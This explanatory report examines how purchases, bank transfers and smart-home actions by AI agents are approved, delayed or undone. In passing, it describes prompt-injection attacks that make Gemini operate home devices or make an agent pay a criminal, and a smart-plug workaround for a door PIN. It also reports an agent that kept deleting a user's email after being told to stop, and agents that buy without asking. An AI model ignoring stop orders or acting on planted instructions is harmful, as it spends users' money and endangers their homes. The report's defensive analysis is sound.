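The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify developed with several large retailers, covers the earlier stages of an order. It gives agents a common way to search catalogs and use shops' checkouts. AP2 is an optional extension to UCP and is active only when both the shop and the shopping platform support it. UCP then requires the Checkout Mandate to include the shop's signature, so that both sides have signed the same terms. A UCP purchase without AP2 doesn't produce these mandates, and the buyer probably couldn't tell from the screen that they were missing.

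OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025. ACP originally supported Instant Checkout, which let people complete a purchase inside a ChatGPT conversation while the shop remained the official seller. In March 2026 OpenAI narrowed ACP's scope to focus on finding products and gave shops more freedom to run their own checkouts. This moved approval closer to the shop's own checkout, where the seller already has an order page and the bank has its usual checks. AAIF takes the change as evidence that new protocols have to work with the systems shops have already built.

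| System | Main developers | What it does | How the buyer's approval enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google, now at the FIDO Alliance | Records what the buyer authorized | Signed mandates |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | Companion to AP2 that gives shops and issuers a record to check independently | Signed record |
| Agent tokens | Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe, separately | Let an agent pay without the card number | Depends on the company; the token alone doesn't prove what the buyer wanted |
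| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | Identifies an agent on an ordinary website and shows whether it is browsing or paying | Elsewhere; it identifies the agent |
| UCP | Google and Shopify | Connects agents to shops | Mandates, if both sides support AP2 |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | Connects ChatGPT to shops, mainly to find products since March 2026 | Mostly at the shop's own checkout |

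One order could use several of these systems. The assistant might find the shoes through UCP, prove the buyer's approval with AP2 and pay with a token from Visa. To make this easier, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are working on compatible agent payments, according to McConvey (2026) in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. PYMNTS, a payments news site, forecasts in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) that no single protocol will win. For now, the same request may lead to a signed mandate in one app and an ordinary "Buy" button in another.

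### Which purchases still end with a human tap?

People probably still approve most ordinary purchases made through chat assistants. After the change to the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), shoppers who find shoes in ChatGPT will usually complete the purchase at the shop's checkout. OpenAI's agents, which can operate websites, are supposed to ask before buying, but they sometimes fail to.

On November 4, 2026, Google began rolling out direct checkout in Canada inside the Gemini app and AI Mode, the chat version of its search engine. The first shops include Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart and Simons. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reports that shoppers pay through Google Pay with their saved cards, and that the AI can place an order with their permission. This is closer to approving a final basket than to signing limits in advance and leaving,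 since the shopper is still using the app when the order goes through.

The best-known exception is Amazon's Auto Buy, which orders a product when its price reaches a level the shopper has set. But Amazon blocks outside agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so a shopper can't simply use another company's assistant to do the same there.

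AP2's version for absent buyers was still far from routine use this summer. On July 28, Lumar, a company that assesses websites, classed AP2 as being in early pilots, with no outside company verified to be running it in production. The FIDO Alliance now develops AP2, and its head, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in September in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it remained unclear how anyone would confirm who was behind an agent's transaction.

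Purchases between pieces of software are the most likely to go through without a person tapping to approve them. An agent working on a larger task may pay a fraction of a cent for some data, using a protocol such as x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase created. Asking a person to approve each of these small payments would be absurd, and the person who assigned the task may never see a checkout. A limit on total spending makes more sense, because the main danger is thousands of tiny charges rather than one bad one.

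Many shoppers seem to want to approve purchases themselves. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 survey by Signicat, 65% welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information, but 69% were uncomfortable letting AI buy things for them. Signicat surveyed 4,050 adults with financial accounts in nine European countries, according to 商傳媒's *歐洲最新調查* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Only 19% would trust AI with a low-value purchase and 8% with a high-value one. As safeguards, 39% wanted the final say over payments and 32% wanted to be able to interrupt or overrule the AI at any time.

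Signicat is a Norwegian company that sells digital identity checks, so it benefits if businesses believe that customers want more proof of authorization. Everyone in the sample had applied for a financial product in the past year, so the sample represents the general public poorly. People's survey answers about AI shopping also may not predict what they do once an assistant has saved them money a few times.

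An Accenture report similarly found that one in ten consumers already trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval, according to *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026). The gap in Signicat's results between cheap and expensive purchases suggests that a low spending cap would make some people more willing to let an agent buy on its own. Most people would apparently still rather confirm the purchase of a $120 pair of shoes themselves.

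## How do payment holds and cancellation windows work?

Amazon's Auto Buy places orders without asking the shopper at the time of purchase, then gives them a period to cancel. How useful that period is depends on whether the shopper sees the notice, what they bought and how they paid.

### Amazon's Auto Buy

ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* explains how to set up Auto Buy. The shopper opens a product's page in the Amazon app, picks the size and color, and asks the shopping assistant for a price alert. The assistant shows the current price and the lowest price of the past 30 days, and the shopper enters a target price. Ticking the "Auto Buy" box on the review screen then creates a standing rule for that product, similar to the limits a buyer can sign in advance under AP2.

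From then on, the assistant checks the price every 30 minutes, according to Amazon's *It's the season for savings* (2025). When the price reaches the target, the assistant places the order with the shopper's default card and address and notifies them. The shopper can cancel for free within 24 hours. If the price doesn't reach the target within six months, the request expires.

The cancellation and expiry terms come from a page Amazon wrote before it renamed the assistant from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. That month, Volvoikar (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop*, cited the same 24-hour cancellation period from Amazon's Auto Buy FAQ. Amazon's product page, updated on October 29, still offers automatic purchases at a target price but gives neither the cancellation period nor the expiry date. Shoppers would be wise to check both in the app.

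Auto Buy is open only to Prime members and covers only goods that Amazon ships from its own warehouses. When Modern Retail tried it for its *Marketplace Briefing*, users had 24 hours to cancel "before it ships", according to the fine print. This suggests that Amazon waits for the cancellation window to close before shipping the goods.

Customers can cancel an ordinary order shipped by Amazon only until it enters the shipping process, according to Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders*, so they aren't guaranteed a full day to cancel. TurnTo23's *Beware the catch with Amazon 1-click ordering* describes a Prime member who apparently touched the one-click button while trying to read reviews of internet routers. Amazon emailed a confirmation, but he had email alerts turned off and didn't see it until the next morning. The order had shipped within an hour. With a 24-hour window, he would probably have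 seen the email in time to cancel.

Some windows are much shorter than a day. Amazon's *Order cancellations*, a guide for sellers in the UK, gives buyers 30 minutes to cancel an order themselves, after which they have to ask the seller. The repair-parts shop iFixit allows 25 minutes and starts shipping right afterwards, according to iFixit's *How do I cancel my order?*. Half an hour is enough for someone who notices they pressed the wrong button, but it is almost useless if an agent places the order while the buyer is asleep.

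Auto Buy requests last six months, which creates a different problem because people's plans change. Modern Retail gives the example of a shopper who put garden tools on watch months ago, forgot about them and no longer wants them. The shopper may also have bought the tools elsewhere, or moved house without changing the default address. The assistant would still place the order when the price condition was met.

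Quantity limits don't help much with this. A forum post, Slickdeals' *Amazon Auto Buy feature*, lists a maximum of one unit per product but 200 active requests. If that is right, 200 requests averaging $40 could commit a shopper to $8,000 of purchases. A large sale might trigger many of them within a day or two, when the shopper has the most notices to read.

The same assistant has a more cautious feature, Scheduled Actions, which can add items to a cart for the customer to review and check out, as Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports. Amazon's example is adding a sunscreen to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer hasn't bought it in the past two months. The second condition would deal with some of the forgotten garden tools. Amazon doesn't charge customers who ignore a Scheduled Action, but an Auto Buy purchase goes through if they ignore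 the notice, so someone who uses both has to remember which one they chose for each product.

### What happens to the money when a buyer cancels?

Card payments usually have two stages. When a customer places an order, the shop asks the customer's bank for authorization. The bank checks the card and reserves the money so the customer can't spend it elsewhere. The shop collects the money in a later step called capture, typically when it ships the goods.

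An authorization holds the customer's money but doesn't delay the order. The shop can pack and ship while the bank reserves the funds, so a "pending" charge on a bank statement doesn't mean that anyone is waiting for the customer's approval.

Amazon captures the payment when the order ships, unless shipping is delayed. According to Amazon's *Authorizations*, an order for several items may have a single authorization, and Amazon charges the full amount once everything has shipped or five days after the order date, whichever comes first. A customer could therefore pay for a delayed item before it ships.

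If the customer cancels before capture, there is no payment to refund. Amazon tells the bank that it no longer needs the authorization, and the bank releases the money in five to seven days. Amazon's *Pending Charges for Canceled Orders* warns that some banks may keep the hold for up to 10 business days. After capture, Amazon has to refund the money, which can take up to seven business days to appear, about as long as releasing a hold.

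Amazon Pay, which other shops use to take payments, separates the stages in the same way. Amazon's *Handling payment for post-purchase order modifications* tells developers they can mark an order as cancelled only if no capture is pending or complete.

When an Auto Buy customer cancels within the 24 hours, the payment should usually still be at the authorization stage, assuming Amazon waits to ship. Cancelling is free, but the hold can still be inconvenient. Macy's *What is an authorization hold?* explains that with a debit card, the bank reserves money from the customer's own account. If someone with $300 in their account cancels the assistant's order for a $250 vacuum cleaner after an hour, they may still have only $50 to spend for the next week. With a credit card, the hold reduces the available credit instead, which is easier for most people to live with.

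### Why do instant bank transfers leave so little to undo?

An instant bank transfer has no comparable gap between reserving money and collecting it. The money moves from one account to another, often within seconds. In the UK, the recipient's bank must normally make incoming money available within two hours of receiving it, according to the law firm Freshfields. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but usually needs the recipient's cooperation, and a criminal will have moved the money on.

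Any useful delay therefore has to come before the transfer. Since October 30, 2024, UK banks and other payment companies have been allowed to hold some outgoing payments for up to four business days. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, presents these holds as a way to prevent scams in which the victim makes the payment.

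The bank can delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must have those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and it can then delay the payment for up to three more business days (Financial Institutions News, *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October*, 2024). If a customer orders a transfer on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish grounds and until the end of Friday to decide. If the customer orders it on Thursday, the final deadline is the following Wednesday because weekends don't count.

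A large or unusual payment doesn't justify a delay by itself. According to Grant Thornton's *Final guidance on delayed payments to prevent APP fraud*, the bank needs an objective factual basis, not just speculation. Once the bank has established that it should make the payment, it must do so without waiting for the fourth day. It must also tell the customer about the delay, and it is liable for any interest and charges the delay causes. These conditions protect people with a legitimate reason to pay somebody new.

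The power to delay a payment is optional, according to the FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024). It also covers only suspected fraud. If an AI agent misreads an invoice and pays a real plumber £900 instead of £90, nobody has been dishonest and the bank has no grounds for a delay. A prompt injection that leads an agent to pay a criminal would probably qualify, since the person who planted the instructions is a dishonest third party. But the bank may have to suspect this from the payment alone, without seeing the web page that misled the agent.

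### Singapore's waits and some newer schemes

Singapore relies more on fixed triggers. Its central bank's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, requires banks to impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after someone activates a digital security token, the feature in a banking app that approves transactions. During that time, the user can't take high-risk actions such as adding a new payee or raising a transfer limit. A criminal who has just set up the victim's account on another phone therefore can't empty the account immediately, and the victim has 12 hours to notice the alert.

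A second rule applies when an account holds at least S$50,000 and transfers would take out more than half of it within 24 hours. The bank must either block the transaction until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and hold or block it for at least 24 hours. The first option is per-action consent, and the second can amount to a long countdown.

Neither rule depends on whether a payment looks dishonest, so both could catch some mistakes by AI agents as well as fraud. However, an ordinary shopping error would rarely be large enough to trigger the second rule.

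PASMI's *Антифрод банков в 2026 году* reports that Russian banks may delay a transfer for 48 hours, even if the customer has confirmed it. Since the start of 2026, they have checked payments against 12 signs of fraud instead of six, including the device and recent changes to the customer's phone number. Under these checks, a payment that an AI agent makes from its own cloud computer may resemble fraud. In June, Russia's lower house of parliament passed a law allowing banks to pause suspicious transfers for up to six hours, according to REGIONS.RU's *Новый срок блокировки* (2026).

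India's central bank has drafted rules that would let account holders choose someone they trust to approve electronic transfers within one hour, the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported in November 2026. The rules would apply from 2027 and would also require banks to offer an emergency stop switch. Presumably a transfer would lapse if the trusted person didn't reply in time, which would make the approval a form of per-action consent with a deadline. It might suit an older parent whose AI assistant pays the bills, provided the trusted person can respond within the hour.

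A separate Indian proposal would let banks immediately hold amounts linked to fraud in the recipient's account and give the account holder 20 days to explain the transactions, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). This could save money that got past a delay at the sending bank, but only if it was still in the account. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) reports that a bill in the US House would allow longer holds on suspicious checks and wire transfers.

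### Do bank delays reduce fraud?

The evidence on how well delays work is thin, mainly because banks use them alongside many other checks. PASMI reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Russian banks stopped about 16.8 million attempted thefts worth around 1.8 trillion rubles, while criminals completed 495,800 worth 7.4 billion rubles. The banks therefore appear to have stopped more than 99% of attempted theft by value.

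That figure covers everything the banks did, including outright refusals, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 48-hour wait. It may also include repeated attempts on the same account, which would make the total much larger than the amount criminals could have stolen. To measure the effect of the delay, a bank would have to compare similar suspicious payments with and without one, then count how many customers cancelled and how many lost money.

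The disruption to legitimate payments is just as hard to measure, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software flags 80 of those, along with one in every thousand legitimate payments. The bank would then delay about 1,000 legitimate payments, more than twelve for each fraudulent one it delays. These rates are invented, but fraud is rare enough that even a good detector will mostly flag legitimate payments.

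A delay of a few hours is a nuisance for most honest customers, but it is much worse for someone who has to pay a deposit by five o'clock or lose an apartment. The UK requires banks to pay as soon as they have resolved their doubts, which therefore seems better for honest customers than a fixed wait. However, scammers find it harder to coach a customer through a fixed wait.

### The EU's 14-day right of withdrawal

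Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU), someone who buys goods from a business online or by phone can usually withdraw from the contract within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason and whatever the shop's own policy. For services, the 14 days usually run from the date of the contract. If the seller fails to inform the buyer of this right, the period can last up to 12 months longer.

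To cancel, the buyer tells the seller, then has 14 days to send the goods back. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of hearing from the buyer, but can wait until the goods arrive or the buyer proves they have been sent. The buyer normally pays the return postage. If an agent orders the wrong running shoes, its user can try them on indoors and return them. If the user runs in them and gets them muddy, the seller can deduct the loss in value from the refund.

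Since June 19, 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function, so customers can withdraw from a contract without writing a letter or finding the right email address.

But the right has exceptions, and several cover errands that people are likely to give an assistant:

- food and other goods that spoil quickly
- goods made to the buyer's specifications
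- sealed goods that the buyer has opened, if health or hygiene makes them unsuitable for return
- hotel rooms, car rental, catering and leisure activities booked for a specific date
- downloads and streams that have started, if the buyer agreed to this and acknowledged losing the right to withdraw

Concert tickets and restaurant deposits therefore generally fall outside it. So do purchases from private individuals, which matters if an agent shops for secondhand goods.

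The exception for downloads is a particular problem with AI agents because buyers often give their agreement and acknowledgement by ticking a box at checkout. An agent completing the order may tick it as just another required field, and its user then has no right to return the film or e-book. Requiring per-action consent for that box would make sense even when the price is only a few euros.

Auto Buy is a U.S. service, and U.S. law gives shoppers no general right to return online purchases, so returns depend mainly on the shop's own policy.

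### How much is an undo window worth?

The value of an undo window comes down to four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the order is wrong, *L* the loss if the buyer recovers nothing, *q* the chance that the buyer reads the notice in time, and *s* the share of the loss that a buyer who does so can recover. If the order is wrong, there are two possibilities. With probability *q* the buyer acts in time and loses only (1 − *s*) × *L*. With probability 1 − *q* the buyer misses the notice and loses all of *L*. Taking the average and multiplying by *p* gives:

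expected loss = *p* × *L* × (1 − *q* × *s*)

Suppose an agent places a $100 order and has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. Without an undo window, the expected loss is $5. The other numbers in this table are also assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes.

| Order | *q* | *s* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, app notifications on | 0.8 | 1 | $1.00 |
| Headphones, notifications off, email only | 0.2 | 1 | $4.00 |
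| Headphones, notice missed | 0 | 1 | $5.00 |
| Fresh food, mostly packed when the buyer cancels | 0.8 | 0.2 | $4.20 |
| Instant transfer to a stranger | 0.8 | 0.05 | $4.80 |

Because the formula multiplies *q* by *s*, improving one barely helps when the other is close to zero. A buyer who misses the notice won't claim even a full refund, and one who gets it promptly can recover little if the food is already in the van. If the chance of reading the notice rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the headphone buyer saves another 50 cents on average, but the fresh food buyer saves only another 10 cents.

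ConsumerAffairs warns that Auto Buy users who turn off app notifications won't see their price alerts. They could presumably also miss the notice that an order has gone through. Amazon could reduce this risk by not letting users turn on Auto Buy while notifications are off.

For fresh food and bank transfers, reducing *p* or *L* is more effective, for example by showing the basket before ordering or capping the amount. Reducing *p* would also help with forgotten requests. If the chance that the shopper no longer wants the headphones grows from 5% to 20% over several months, the expected loss with notifications on rises from $1 to $4. Letting requests expire after one month would avoid much of that increase.

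The formula leaves out returns after the window closes. A parcel on the doorstep is much harder to miss than a notification, so a right to return goods works even for people who never read their messages. Let *q*₂ be the chance that the buyer misses the notice but returns the goods in time, and *s*₂ the share they recover after paying the postage. The expected loss becomes:

*p* × *L* × (1 − *q* × *s* − *q*₂ × *s*₂)

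If *q*₂ is 0.7 and *s*₂ is 0.9, the expected loss on the headphones with notifications off falls from $4.00 to $0.85, which is lower than with notifications on and no right of return. For durable goods, a 14-day return period could easily matter more than a 24-hour cancellation window, but it doesn't reduce the expected loss on the fresh food.

*L* can also be much larger than the price. Ordering the wrong phone charger means losing $15 and making a trip to the post office, but ordering the wrong part for a medical device could leave someone without the device over a weekend. A buyer who reads the notice may still overlook the mistake, so *q* should be the chance that they read it and realize something is wrong. *q* will be lower if the notice contains only "Your order has been placed" than if it shows the product, size, price and address.

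Even so, Auto Buy may be a good deal for many shoppers. Amazon reports that customers save an average of 20% per purchase. For someone who already meant to buy a $100 pair of headphones, that saving would outweigh an expected loss of $5, even if they never read a notice. But the 20% is Amazon's own figure, and it doesn't count as a saving if the shopper would otherwise have bought nothing.

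## How do smart homes confirm an action before a door opens or an appliance starts?

Smart homes do most of their checking before an action because cancellation windows and refunds don't help much with doors and ovens. Depending on the device, someone may have to say a PIN, carry an authorized phone or press a button on the appliance, or an alarm may sound in the garage.

### Unlocking a door with Google Assistant

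Google's procedure splits the work between two companies. Google Assistant handles the conversation, and the lock's manufacturer decides whether to open the lock. When someone says "Unlock the door", this happens:

1. The assistant sends the unlock command to the manufacturer's online service.
2. The service leaves the door locked and returns an error code meaning that the command needs a PIN.
3. The assistant asks for the security code, either aloud or on a screen.
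4. The assistant sends the unlock command again with the code attached.
5. The service checks the code. If it is right, the door unlocks. If it is wrong, the assistant asks again.

Even if the assistant mishears a request, it can't open the lock without a valid code, so the code requirement is an enforced stop. But unlike the payment codes that dynamic linking requires, a door PIN normally stays the same, so anyone who overhears the PIN can use it later.

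Manufacturers decide whether and when to limit wrong PIN guesses. Google provides an error message they can use after too many failed attempts, which sends the user to the lock's own app. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so at ten seconds a guess, someone could say all of them in about 28 hours. A limit of five guesses would reduce the chance of success to one in 2,000.

The yes-or-no check in Google's air conditioner example has a small gap. After the user agrees to 28 degrees, the assistant resends only the instruction to switch to heat, so the manufacturer's service has to supply the temperature. If someone else changed the setting in the meantime, the user's yes could apply to a temperature they never heard. This hardly matters for an air conditioner, but a developer using the same pattern for an oven would be wise to send the temperature back too.

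Manufacturers can add a check to any device. Google makes some checks compulsory and won't certify a product without them.

| Action | Google's minimum check |
|---|---|
| Unlock a door | PIN |
| Open or close a door, garage door, gate or window | PIN |
| Disarm a security system | PIN |
| Turn a camera on or off | PIN |
| Restart or update a router, or change its network controls | PIN |
| Set the temperature of an air conditioner in Japan | Yes or no |
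| Lock a door, arm a security system, open blinds | None, though manufacturers can add a yes or no |
| Turn on a light, heater or oven | None |

The PINs Google requires mostly guard against intruders. Requiring one for the router serves this purpose too, since restarting it can take cameras offline for a few minutes. Starting an oven in an empty house is arguably more dangerous, but Google leaves that check to the manufacturer. Google's list also has no entry for scenes, which change several devices with one command, so the manufacturer has to decide whether an "I'm home" scene that includes the front door needs a PIN.

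Manufacturers can also make a check depend on circumstances. In Google's example, a door needs no challenge if the owner's keyfob is nearby. This seems like a good compromise for someone carrying shopping bags, but a keyfob left just inside the door could let a stranger skip the challenge too.

### What do people think of saying a PIN aloud?

Ponticello, Fassl and Krombholz (2021), in *Exploring Authentication for Security-Sensitive Tasks on Smart Home Voice Assistants*, interviewed 16 people in Germany, Austria and Italy, most of whom used Amazon's Alexa. Alexa's standard check at the time was a spoken four-digit PIN, which was optional for purchases.

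The interviewers showed each person four illustrated scenarios in random order:

- sending a small amount of money during a dinner party
- paying a regular bill while watching TV with a partner
- unlocking the front door while carrying groceries
- checking bank transactions with dirty hands while children run around

They began by asking what problems could arise, without mentioning security, so as not to steer people toward it.

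Participants worried most about people who could overhear the code. "I trust my friends, but not with my money," one said. Some would happily share the code with a partner, while others thought about what might happen after a bad breakup. They expected children to learn it quickly and use it mostly for pranks, though one participant imagined a child using it to top up a phone.

One participant was sure people would use their debit card PIN as their voice code. If that is common, a guest who overhears the door code might also learn the resident's PIN. Changing the code often would help, but participants already found it hard to keep several codes apart.

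The front door is probably the worst place for a spoken PIN. The user says it outside, where a neighbor or passerby near the door may overhear the code that opens it. Most participants wanted stronger checks in public places than inside the home.

They did see some value in the code. A PIN that everyone in the house knows is poor proof of identity, but it can still show that somebody meant to give the command. Nobody says it by accident in conversation, so it can stop a command that the assistant has misheard. Ponticello and colleagues cite earlier research that found more than 1,000 phrases in TV shows, news and audiobooks that could wake a voice assistant.

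Most participants would have preferred voice recognition because it takes no extra effort. But many had seen it fail, and one pointed out that a voice changes with a cold or early in the morning. Some also worried that a criminal could play back a recording. Amazon didn't recommend voice recognition as a security check at the time. Cloned voices have since become cheaper and more convincing, so voice recognition is probably a worse choice now than it was then. Combining it with a code, as several participants suggested, would still be better than using either alone.

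Participants were also too confident that they would notice an attack. One reasoned that people inside would hear someone yelling at Alexa from the garden, but researchers had already used a laser to send silent commands to a Google Home behind a window 75 meters away. A PIN would still help against such an attack, unless the attacker knew it.

The participants were 29 years old on average. Most of the features in the scenarios weren't available in central Europe, so the participants were reacting to pictures. The interviews are good evidence of what worries people about spoken PINs, but they can't show how often an overheard code leads to a theft.

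### Phones, keys and sensors

Confirming on a phone avoids the problem of eavesdroppers. The assistant can send a notification, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or passcode. Some participants liked this idea, but one said it would defeat the point of Alexa, since anyone who has to pick up the phone might as well do the whole task there.

*Non-Invasive Challenge Response Authentication for Voice Transactions with Smart Home Behavior* (Hayashi and Ruggiero, 2020) tried to remove that step for voice payments of up to $50. The system uses presence and light sensors to check whether activity in the home looks normal, and approves the payment if it does. In simulations, this cut the total response time from 7.3 seconds with a phone notification to 3.5 seconds. It would work badly for doors, because a dinner guest could give a command on a normal evening and the system would approve it.

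Apple's Siri generally asks people to unlock their iPhone before it will open a door lock, so the phone's passcode or face scan serves as the step-up check. Matter, a standard that lets home devices from different companies work together, allows a lock to reject remote commands that don't include a valid PIN. The lock checks the PIN, so the rule applies whichever app or assistant sends the command. But an app could store the PIN and send it automatically, and then the PIN would prove only that the command came from that app.

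Google introduced another option, keyless entry, in November 2026 (Alexander, 2026, *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home*). The user adds a digital home key to Google Wallet on a compatible Android phone and, if the lock supports Aliro, a standard for such keys, can tap the phone on the lock or walk up to it (HelenTech, 2026, *Google Home、Google ウォレットへのホームキー追加や Gemini の聞き返し改善など多数更新*). The feature is still in public preview.

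Tapping to unlock is per-action consent, since the user has to make a deliberate movement at the door. Hands-free unlocking is closer to a standing rule, because the phone's arrival counts as a request. The owner doesn't have to say anything, but might unlock the door unintentionally, for example by stopping to talk to a neighbor on the way back from the mailbox.

### Shared homes, children and guests

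A voice assistant in the kitchen takes commands from anyone in the room. When a household switches its speakers to Gemini for Home, Google's newer voice assistant, everyone in the home can use it immediately, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Household managers can limit searches of the camera history to people whose voices the system recognizes, or open them to guests and children. They can also filter answers for guests and set parental controls.

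In April, Google also added controls for pausing access and scheduling quiet periods, which can apply to guests and supervised accounts or to the whole home, according to its release notes (Google, 2026). A quiet period limits what a child can do at night. The answer filters only control what the assistant says, so a child might still be able to turn on a heater when they are on.

The same month, Google brought back Continued Conversation, an optional feature that keeps the microphone on for a few seconds after each answer so people can speak again without saying "Hey Google". It also works for guests. Google says the software has become better at ignoring background chatter, but the microphone picks up more chatter when it stays on longer. In a busy household, that is a reason to keep a PIN on the few commands that could cause harm.

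A separate code is much better for guests than the household's spoken PIN. Owners of the Nest x Yale lock can manage passcodes, schedule guest access and see the lock's history in the Google Home app. A cleaner could have a code that works only on Tuesday mornings, and the owner could later delete it without making everyone else learn a new one.

The 2021 interviews also produced a few ideas for shared homes. One participant would have allowed payments only from the study, not from speakers in the hallway or the children's room. Ponticello and colleagues suggest a guard mode that the household would turn on at night or when leaving. Turning it off would require a strong check, but everyday commands after that could use weaker ones. Most of the inconvenience would then come when someone returns home.

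### What can Gemini open?

Google's Gemini app for phones can control lights, heaters, window shutters and washing machines, but it can't complete security actions that require a PIN, according to a Google help page. The older Google Assistant allows some of these actions with a PIN. If someone asks Gemini to unlock a door, it opens the Google Home app or links to it, and the user has to unlock the door there. Google also warns people not to rely on Gemini where a device that failed to start or stop could injure someone.

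By November 2024, Google had already kept Gemini from performing some actions on locks, gates, cameras and garage doors. Willison (2024) noticed the restriction and took it as a sign that the company had thought at least a little about prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers showed that hidden instructions could make Gemini operate devices in a home. Google has since said that one of its defenses against such attacks is asking the user to confirm certain risky actions.

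For doors, sending the user to another app is safer than asking for confirmation inside the conversation. Hidden text might cause Gemini to request an action or describe it misleadingly, but it can't tap a button in the Google Home app. Gemini can operate heaters and shutters directly, so the restriction doesn't protect them. For those devices, a confirmation would help most when the command arises while Gemini is reading an email or web page, since the user is less likely to have asked for it.

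When a user connects Gemini to Google Home, the permission also covers devices the household adds or shares later. Someone who agreed when the house had only smart lamps has therefore agreed to let Gemini control a heater installed afterward.

The block on doors inconveniences some users. In August 2025 a cyclist who used to open the garage by speaking to a watch complained that this no longer worked with Gemini (ElPell, in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*). A Google community specialist suggested going back to Google Assistant, which still supported it. Watch users can do that, but a household that has switched its speakers to Gemini for Home can't switch them back.

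A driver had the same problem after Gemini replaced the assistant in the car (Joe, in *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*). Someone replied with a workaround that uses a spare smart plug with nothing connected to it. The owner sets a rule in the lock's app that unlocks the door whenever the plug turns on, then asks the assistant to turn on the plug. Google's software treats this like turning on a lamp, so it doesn't require a PIN. However, this lets anyone who can talk to the assistant unlock the door, and so can a hidden instruction that gets Gemini to turn on the plug.

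This is worse than "suboptimal", the word used in the reply. Still, people will look for such workarounds if the safe method is too inconvenient. The phone key solves the driver's problem better than either the block or the plug.

### Agents from other companies

Since September 2026, agents such as Claude and OpenClaw have been able to control Google Home devices and read the home's history, beginning with some paying subscribers in the US. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that door locks remain off limits. This restriction seems wise, because OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's email after being told to stop.

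Home Assistant, a system that people can run on their own hardware, leaves more to the owner. One set of its tools lets an AI agent control only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants, while another lets it read everything and perform any action. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, an agent can use all the sets by default. A newly connected agent may therefore have access to a front door that the owner has hidden from voice assistants, unless the owner also turns off the broader set.

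HelenTech reported in November that Google's Gemini for Home now prompts the user with a question such as "Which bedroom?" when several devices match a request, instead of choosing one itself. This helps when the request is vague, but it won't catch a command that Gemini misinterprets without detecting any ambiguity.

### Routines that run with nobody speaking

A routine is a set of actions that starts at a certain time or when something happens. A PIN doesn't fit routines well, because there may be nobody home to say it. The software then has to skip the action or accept permission the owner gave earlier.

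The Gemini phone app skips actions it doesn't support. Skipping is safe when the action is unlocking a door, but not always when it is closing one. Google requires a PIN to open or close a garage door. If a "leaving home" routine turns off the lights and closes the garage, and Gemini skips the second step, the house is left dark with the garage open, which makes it easier to burgle. The app should at least tell the user which step it skipped.

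In January 2026, Google let Google Home automations arm a security system but not disarm it. This distinction is sensible because arming the system at the wrong time is annoying, but a mistaken disarming may go unnoticed until after a theft.

In May, Google began letting households use what a camera sees to start an automation. The owner describes the event in ordinary words, such as a raccoon near the trash bin or a red BMW entering the driveway. With face recognition turned on, the event can also be a particular person getting out of a car. The AI model then has to detect the event correctly. Mistaking a neighbor's red Audi for the BMW is fine if it only turns on the porch light, but a lock or a heater would need a more reliable trigger.

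Since November, outside agents have also been able to create and manage automations in Google Home. Unlike a single action, such as turning on a lamp, an automation is a standing rule that may keep running long after the user has forgotten the conversation, so the user should see the trigger as well as the action before approving it. For example, a user might agree to turn on the bedroom heater once, but not every day at noon. Google also needs to apply its ban on door locks to these automations, or an agent could schedule an action that it isn't allowed to take directly.

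### The five-second warning before a garage door closes

US law requires a short countdown before some garage doors close. The rule, 16 CFR 1211.14, covers what the industry calls unattended operation, where the person closing the door may not be near it. Matias, of the opener manufacturer The Genie Company, gives the example of someone who closes the door by phone from the office or from across the continent. A timer that closes the door after an hour also counts as unattended operation.

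LegalFix's *Unattended operation requirements* reproduces the rules for garage doors that can be closed by a phone or timer. Before the door starts to close, an alarm must sound and a light must flash in the garage for at least five seconds. Pressing the wall button, a remote or the keypad during that time must keep the door from closing, and pressing one while the door is moving must stop it. If a safety sensor makes the door reverse, the system may try once more. After two failed attempts, it must not respond to the phone or timer until somebody uses one of the ordinary controls.

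In the countdowns described earlier, the user was the person who could stop the action. With a garage door, the user may be miles away and not hear the alarm, while a stranger in the garage can cancel the command. This makes sense because the person under the door is the one in danger. An alarm also solves the main problem with countdowns, because it is much harder to miss than a notification.

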